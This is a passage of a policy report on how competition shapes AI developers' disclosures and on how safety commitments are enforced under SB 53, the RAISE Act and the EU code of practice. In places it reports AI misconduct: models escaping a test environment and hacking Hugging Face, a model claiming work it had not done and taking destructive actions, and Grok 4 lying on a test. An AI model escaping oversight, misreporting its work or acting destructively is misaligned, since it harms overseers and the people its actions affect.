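Some companies that sell to businesses see no need for this kind of disclosure. One that declined to take part told the researchers it was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Large customers can often get the information they need under a confidentiality agreement, so even strong demand from businesses may not lead a developer to publish anything.

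IBM's score is also higher than customer demand alone would explain. It earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model, including those for water use and for an organisation chart of the staff involved. Few customers would have chosen Granite because IBM published an organisation chart, so IBM's managers probably also wanted to do well in the index.

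## Disclosure under competitive pressure since 2019

OpenAI published the size of GPT-2 in 2019 and of GPT-3 in 2020, but did not disclose the size of GPT-4 in 2023. Over the same period, it went from a research laboratory with no products to the maker of the world's best-known chatbot. Its record is therefore a good place to look for evidence that competition makes developers more secretive.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

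OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) disclosed that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, chosen by following links that Reddit users liked. OpenAI withheld the weights, dataset and training code because it feared that people would use the model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It first released only a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, and published the full weights in November 2019 after seeing no significant misuse.

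Commercial competition was probably not the reason for this caution. OpenAI had no product that an open GPT-2 could have undercut, and almost a year earlier it had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In a follow-up after six months, OpenAI noted that Hugging Face had also decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of a similar model.

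Other developers made OpenAI's secrecy less useful by replicating its work. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University also replicated it in August, though neither had a background in language modelling. OpenAI had said in May that the likelihood of replication affected its decisions. But when it released the full model, it said it had kept to its original plan even though others had released larger models since August, so rivals don't seem to have sped up the release.

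With GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access through an API and did not release the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for its research, the models were too large for most people to run, and it could cut off customers who misused them. The first reason was commercial, but OpenAI still disclosed the model's 175 billion parameters, its architecture and the rough mix of its training data in its paper on GPT-3. Commercial interest therefore led OpenAI to withhold the weights but not the design. Few other companies could have trained such a large model in 2020, so publishing its design carried less risk than it would later.

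By March 2023, many companies were trying to match ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily meant to keep competitors from replicating its work quickly (Kahn, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, 2023). In an interview for Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, he said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

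This is the clearest case of competition causing a leading developer to disclose less about design. Sutskever's answer is more believable than most corporate explanations because giving safety as the main reason would have sounded better.

Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed to OpenAI's secrecy, since developers of image generators already faced copyright suits over their training data. When Vincent asked whether this fear was why OpenAI kept its data secret, Sutskever replied that training data is technology and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the parameter count. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether the data was free of pirated material. Copyright could explain the secrecy about data, but not about the number of parameters or chips, which would be of little use to a copyright plaintiff.

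OpenAI was more open about facts that rivals couldn't use. The GPT-4 report showed that the company had accurately predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller training runs, but didn't explain the methods. It also disclosed that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark were accidentally included in the training data, so OpenAI had excluded that benchmark from its results. By 2025 no company in the transparency index adequately disclosed this kind of overlap. Competition does little to explain that change, since rivals couldn't use the information.

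### Late and missing model cards

By 2025, leading developers usually published a model card or system card when they released a major model. Four releases in 2025 and 2026 departed from this custom:

| Model | Public release | Model card | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The full report would follow general availability |
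| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | n/a | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Last updated 20 August 2025 | Up to 42 days | None found |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | None found |

These cards mostly report test results, so fear of imitation doesn't explain well why companies published them late or not at all. If competition was responsible, it was probably because it made companies hurry.

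Google's delay drew the most criticism. The company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", so the White House and Seoul commitments were clearly meant to cover models like it. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published any documentation.

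The model card Google eventually published, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was six pages long. In it, the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once for each model family, after the family became generally available. A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the public could first use the model. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit.

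In August 2025, British parliamentarians signed the campaign group PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's page lists 63 signatories, though press reports gave the number as 60. The letter argued that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the model is called. This is a strong point, because calling a model "experimental" does not reduce the harm its users could cause.

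In the letter, the lawmakers also complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google replied that the institute and other outside testers had tested it, and that the company was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had avoided the same question from journalists in April, so public pressure may have produced this small disclosure, five months after the model's release.

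Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, blamed a "race to the bottom" among companies rushing models to market. He also considered two more specific possibilities, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it finished testing, or it might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. Google's statements fit the second possibility better. Competition could still have encouraged such a policy, since a "preview" label lets a company win users before it has written its documentation.

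Google slowed down for safety tests at least once during this period, despite facing the same rivals. In *Gemini 2.5*, a post about updates to the same family of models, the company said it was taking extra time to evaluate a new reasoning mode called Deep Think and to consult safety experts.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The White House pledge covered only models more powerful than the frontier, so on a literal reading OpenAI had probably not broken it.

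The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in testing. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4o had not. A security researcher told CyberScoop that many businesses would probably upgrade from GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's most popular model with companies. A model can therefore reach a very large number of people even if it isn't its developer's most powerful.

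Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report. If it had mainly wanted to keep information from rivals, it would have had more reason to withhold the stronger models' test results, so saving staff time is a more likely motive. In May 2025, after the criticism, OpenAI launched a web page for its safety results and promised to publish them more often, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

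xAI gave no reason at all. It presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration that, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), never mentioned the antisemitic posts that Grok had made the day before. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed and got no reply. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he didn't give the results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, which is a reminder that rivals can also put pressure on each other to disclose.

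xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on a test of practical virology, while human experts scored 22%. Grok 4 also lied in 43% of cases on a test that gives models a reason to lie. xAI had added filters against biological weapons and judged the overall risk to be low. The public could use Grok 4 for six weeks before xAI disclosed any of this, unless it had published an earlier version of the card.

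### Safety frameworks that take rivals into account

Two developers have changed their safety frameworks in ways that refer openly to competition. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it would not deploy a model with a "high" risk rating unless safeguards reduced the risk to "medium". In April 2025 it added an exception, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

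The exception concerns safeguards rather than publication, and the promise to acknowledge an adjustment is a commitment to disclose. However, to use the exception properly, OpenAI would need to know how well its rival's safeguards work. If the rival had published little, OpenAI might have to guess, and it would have a commercial reason to guess that the safeguards were weak. Secrecy at one company could therefore lead another to lower its standards.

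The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI would assess before release. OpenAI may publish less as a result, because it can't report the results of tests it no longer runs. Kahn and Nolan found that some experts praised OpenAI for explaining its decisions more clearly, while others were alarmed by the changes.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models' abilities. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also took on new reporting duties, including regular public reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of its safety goals.

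Competition was the main stated reason for this change, but the change did not make Anthropic's policy less transparent. Anthropic gave up a promise that could have risked its place among the leading developers, and added promises that were much less risky. If other companies follow the same pattern, competition will weaken commitments to act before it weakens commitments to publish. The reports would still be less useful in one respect, because readers may learn that safeguards are inadequate without any guarantee that Anthropic will stop, as the old policy required.

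### Meta and its closed models

For several years, Meta was the leading American developer of open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that Meta didn't make its money selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. It could also expect open weights to attract recruits and outside developers.

Meta became less open in two steps. In April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 with a brief model card but, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes, no technical report. In 2026 it introduced a new model family, Muse, and kept the weights of its main model, Muse Spark, closed.

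A change of leadership plausibly explains the second step. In mid-2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, recruited from the data company Scale AI, and the new team had no history of open releases to protect. But Meta released Llama 4 before the reorganisation, so the new leadership can't explain the first step.

Competition could explain both, since anyone, including rivals, can study an open model and build on it. Safety could too. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. Meta's published statements don't settle which reason mattered most, but internal documents from early 2025 might, especially if they showed what Meta's managers thought rivals had learned from Llama.

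It is unclear whether Meta has since returned to open weights. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that "a major US lab" had recently done so, without naming the company in its introduction. The lab could be Meta, which released a model called Muse Glimmer in August, but the description also fits other developers. Meta has continued to publish model cards documenting its tests since closing its weights, and Free Systems has collected three for Muse models.

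### Competition as a reason to publish

DeepSeek shows that competition can also encourage disclosure. In December 2024 it released the weights of its V3 model with a long technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter in use. OpenAI has never published enough about GPT-4 for outsiders to make the same estimate.

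DeepSeek was a newcomer, so it had a reputation to build and less of a lead to protect. Engineers elsewhere had the weights and a description of the method, so they could at least partly check its claim to have trained a strong model cheaply. But DeepSeek said little about where its training data came from, and Stanford HAI describes it as quite opaque overall.

DeepSeek's success put pressure on OpenAI to be more open. In January 2025 Sam Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model that spring. In August it released two, called gpt-oss, with a card that described their architecture and gave the approximate training time in chip-hours. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks gave a different commercial reason for the plan. He thought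 value was shifting from models to the products that businesses build with them, so OpenAI needed something for customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API. Under either explanation, competition led OpenAI to publish design information that it would probably have kept secret otherwise.

In 2026, a developer's competitive position seemed to affect what it published. On a widely used ranking of model capability that Mozilla reproduced, the top four models on 1 September were closed, and the next four were either open or from developers who had promised to release the weights. This pattern is consistent with leaders protecting their designs while trailing companies use openness to attract users. Meta is a partial exception, because it closed its main model without a clear lead to protect.

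Open weights seem to attract users. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software developers to many models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. That month DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, after Google led for 51 weeks. These figures leave out people who use a company's own app or buy from it directly, so closed models' share of the whole market is probably much larger.

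Competition between open developers rewards some disclosures far more than others. Customers who want to run a model themselves need its weights and architecture but not its training data, which may be why prominent open releases so rarely include a full data recipe. Competition may therefore do a lot to spread information about architecture without revealing any more about what the training data contains.

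### Longer cards and calls for transparency in 2026

Developers published more about their tests in 2026, even as competition intensified. xAI, for example, had disclosed little before. The main text of its Grok 4 card took up seven pages and was almost entirely about safety. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has 26 pages. About 14 cover how well Grok codes, designs and does office work, usually with rivals' scores for comparison, and about eight cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. The company states that the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities.

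As with Anthropic's long cards, the extra pages add almost no information about design. The Grok 4 card describes the training data and methods in one paragraph. The Grok 4.5 card does so in two sentences and a footnote, which mentions data on how people use the coding tool Cursor. Competition seems to have given the company a reason to publish comparisons that might win customers, but not to explain how it built the model.

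Two launches in July 2026 can be compared more directly because both companies faced much the same market. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Elon Musk promoted it as faster and cheaper than comparable models. Forkast reported that it came with no model card or safety results. The company already had experience with such disclosures, having published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April.

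OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Forkast notes that the model's system card described embarrassing faults, including cases where the model claimed to have done work it had not done, took destructive actions, and went beyond what users wanted. OpenAI had extra time to prepare this card because, as AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* explains, the US government had asked it to limit an earlier preview to trusted partners. Even so, competition did not force SpaceXAI to launch without a card, because it finished its own within a week and could have delayed the launch briefly to publish both together.

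Longer model cards are weaker evidence than they appear that voluntary commitments work. California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish some information about risks. A company may therefore have written a longer card in 2026 to comply with the law, to impress customers or to keep an earlier promise, and readers can rarely tell which from the card.

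The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also called publicly for more transparency in September 2026, though their companies still withheld basic facts such as training compute. Critics could reasonably call this hypocritical, but a company that loses by publishing alone may sincerely want a rule that makes all its rivals publish too. A good test of sincerity is whether the company supports a specific, binding requirement to disclose facts it now keeps secret, because it gives up almost nothing by favouring openness in general terms.

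### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Competition, lawsuits, security, haste and changes of leadership can all make a developer publish less, and several may operate at once. They predict different patterns, however:

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of imitation | Firms hide what rivals could copy, and relax once a model is obsolete | Well for GPT-4's design, poorly for late cards |
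| Haste | Cards appear late, especially when rivals are launching models | Fairly well for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, less clearly for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fear of lawsuits | Firms hide training data even for open or retired models | Well for data, poorly for size and compute |
| Security | Firms hide weights and details of safeguards, but publish compute | Well for GPT-2, poorly for secrecy about compute |
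| New leadership | Disclosure changes soon after new managers arrive | Possibly for Muse, but not for Llama 4 |

The best comparisons are between releases from the same company, because its managers, lawyers and rivals stay the same. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models and GPT-5 within days of each other, but described the architecture of only gpt-oss. The commercial value of GPT-5's design is a better explanation for this difference than a change of leadership or a general fear of lawsuits, which would have affected both releases. OpenAI also had a practical reason to describe gpt-oss, since people needed the architecture to run it. It kept the training data for both releases secret, which fits a fear of lawsuits as well as a fear of imitation.

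Disclosures about retired models could help show whether developers keep details secret because they fear competitors or because they fear lawsuits. The training recipe of a model several generations old is worth little to rivals, but a copyright holder may still be able to sue over its data. If OpenAI now published GPT-4's size and training compute but not its data sources, fear of lawsuits would look like the main reason for withholding the data sources. If it continued to withhold all three, habit or a general preference for secrecy would become a more likely explanation.

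Researchers could use public information to test the role of haste. They would record the number of days between each major release and its card, and check whether the delays grew when a rival had launched a competing model in the previous few weeks. They could start with the 28 models in the Free Systems collection, but would have to add models without cards, such as GPT-4.1, to avoid missing the worst cases. They would also need to separate releases before and after disclosure laws took effect. With so few companies and so many launches close together, the result would be suggestive at best. Records of when each company finished its safety tests would be much more informative. A card that was ready on launch day but came out three weeks later would suggest a deliberate policy, while one the company was still writing would suggest haste.

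## How commitments are checked and enforced

No developer is known to have paid a fine for a late or missing system card. The pledges behind those cards had no penalties attached, so people who wanted to hold a company to its word had to rely on publicity, on general laws against deception or, since January 2026, on statutes written for AI. This is how the main options stood in early December 2026:

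| Means | Who can act | Evidence | Penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Published documents | Embarrassment, perhaps lost customers | Frequent |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Published documents, incident reports, staff reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Two sets of public allegations, no known penalty |
| Whistleblower rules in SB 53 | Staff who work on severe risks | Inside knowledge | Court orders and legal fees if the firm retaliates | No known case |
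| Laws against deceptive business practices | Mainly state attorneys general | Public statements, subpoenaed records | Fines, refunds, court orders | Suits by California, Florida and others |
| Securities law | Federal regulators and investors | Statements to investors | Fines and damages | No known case over a leading developer's safety promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general and financial regulator | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
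| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents and access to models on demand | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power to fine since August 2026, no known fine |

Criticism takes little effort and sometimes seems to prompt disclosure, as when Google told British lawmakers that a government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a company that doesn't mind a bad score can ignore it. Critics also can't check a published document against a company's internal records, so they can show that a model card is missing or contradicts another document, but rarely that it is false.

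### What SB 53 turns into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made part of this voluntary practice compulsory on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature stated in *SB 53* (2025) that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

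Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The basic report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card that includes all this information.

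Nothing on that list concerns model architecture, size, training data or training compute. A developer could meet the basic requirement in half a page. The law does indirectly reveal one design fact, because it covers only companies that have at least started a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A separate California law comes closer to model design by requiring developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, days before it took effect, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that its datasets were valuable because nobody else knew what was in them. Developers would likely make the same argument against a law requiring them to disclose architecture or compute.

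SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries, or reports of serious incidents, under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

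Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent roughly that much on computing power and related infrastructure every 13 minutes from July to September 2026, based on Epoch AI's figure. A court's finding that a company broke its own safety policy would probably hurt the company more than the fine would.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

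The first public test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high" under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI said that the safeguards were required only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not.

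The dispute is partly about wording. OpenAI admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the passage in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the passage didn't look ambiguous to him. The law requires a company to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but doesn't specify whether a clarification counts as one. If a company can settle what its framework means in the same document that announces a model, the duty to follow the framework does little to constrain the company.

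The other part is factual. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. An outsider can't resolve this from a system card and would need the test results, and probably access to the model.

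In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, which are easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that under this framework the company is supposed to assess each new model on four risks (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but none of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks.

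OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under that framework, including a "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. According to the Midas Project, however, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that had come to public attention in July because of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would weaken the charge that it ignored its framework. But it would still have to explain why the results were missing from reports that must summarise them.

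The allegations depended on a precise promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate heading for each of the four risks under "risk tiers", so a reader could check the system cards for four ratings and find none. If the company had promised only to "consider" loss of control, readers would have had no rating to look for. SB 53 lets companies write their own rules and punishes them for breaking those rules, which gives them a reason to write loose ones. A bill introduced in New York in May 2026 would close this gap by having a regulator set minimum standards for frameworks. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee.

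When Nolan asked in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December, so no court has ruled on how closely a company must follow its own framework.

### Whistleblowers

Staff can know that a published claim is false long before outsiders suspect it, but they may have signed agreements not to talk. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

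SB 53 bars developers from preventing employees from making certain disclosures or punishing them for doing so. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and report to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

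California's new whistleblower protections for AI workers cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with power to act, but not conversations with journalists. An engineer who noticed that a model card misdescribed the training data would usually have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which would apply only if the engineer reported a breach of a statute. Much of what this report calls model design information therefore falls outside the new protections. New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections.

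### Deception law and California's suit

California's SB 53 did not apply to the most serious incident of its first year, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico). The state said the attack did not reach the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

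The statute defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It was therefore hard to fit an attack that killed nobody and exposed five customers' datasets into any of the four.

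OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. This is stronger evidence of sincerity than general praise for transparency, because the extension would be binding and would have applied to OpenAI's own conduct a month earlier.

California then turned to older laws, and on 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that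 the company broke its own internal policies.

Laws like this are the main legal basis for enforcing a voluntary commitment in the United States. OpenAI did not have to describe its test environments, but once it did, a court could find the description misleading. Privacy policies provide a precedent, because the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's breach of its own policy as deception. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first breach, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook settled with the commission in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement.

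Deception law is much less effective when a company says nothing, because a company that has never disclosed its training compute hasn't misled anyone about it. Courts also tend to dismiss broad claims such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to say as little, and as vaguely, as possible.

The California case shows that investigators with legal powers can learn things that public documents leave out. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A scorecard based on public documents would have missed the rest. Even a subpoena has limits. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts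 and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident.

OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified. He also said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which counters the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless better than it counters the claim that OpenAI misled people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

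The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents were one violation, the maximum would be about $265,000. If the court counted every misleading message to a customer, it could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, which was calculated by counting misleading communications separately. The general consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in how it tests models.

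Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety. The ten counts include four for deceptive or unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida is also trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable. An executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to check a safety claim before the company makes it.

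### Promises to investors

Developers face stricter rules when they sell shares to the public. A company must describe its business and material risks in a registration statement, and investors can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. OpenAI was preparing for a listing when Florida sued it, so its lawyers would have had to decide how to describe the lawsuit to investors.

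Securities law could make some safety claims more reliable. If a developer tells investors that it follows its safety framework but doesn't, the framework can be used as evidence in a securities case. Regulators have brought similar cases on a small scale. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI.

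Securities law will probably do little for disclosure about model design. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that investors can't use the main federal anti-fraud rule to sue a company only for staying silent. They have to show that the omission made another statement misleading. Investors want to know about revenue, lawsuits and costs, and may prefer that the company keep its training methods secret. A company might well disclose its total spending on computing in a filing, but not how much went into any one model.

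### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely copies California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, allows the same redactions, and requires much the same framework and transparency report, with no additional information about model design.

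According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states define such an incident in nearly the same way, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside New York's rule too. The other main differences the firm identifies are penalties that rise to $3 million for repeat violations and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, which lets New York tighten its requirements without passing another law.

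Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) requires a state office to publish a list of those that have filed. Because the duty applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, the public should be able to see from the list which large companies have crossed that threshold. Several of them have never announced that they have. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

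### The EU code of practice

European rules require developers to disclose far more about model design, but mostly to officials. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DLA Piper (2025) notes that this is a tenth of the American threshold.

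The transparency chapter includes a form covering the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, sources of data, training compute and energy use. The transparency index found that developers were least willing to publish similar information. A signatory keeps the form up to date, gives part of it to businesses that build on the model, and shows the rest to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. Officials must protect trade secrets. European regulators can therefore learn how much compute was used to train a model, while everyone else still relies on estimates.

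Developers do have to publish one document, a summary of their training data on an official template. The template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the top 10% of internet domains scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Small firms can list fewer domains, and a general statement is enough for data bought under private licences. Such a summary might have let outsiders link a model to LAION-5B, but it would not have let them search the data for illegal images.

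Most leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. Companies that refuse can expect more questions about how they comply with the act.

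On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to fine these developers. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. No fine or formal finding against a developer was publicly known by early December. Four months is a short time for such a case, and models released before August 2025 don't have to comply fully until August 2027.

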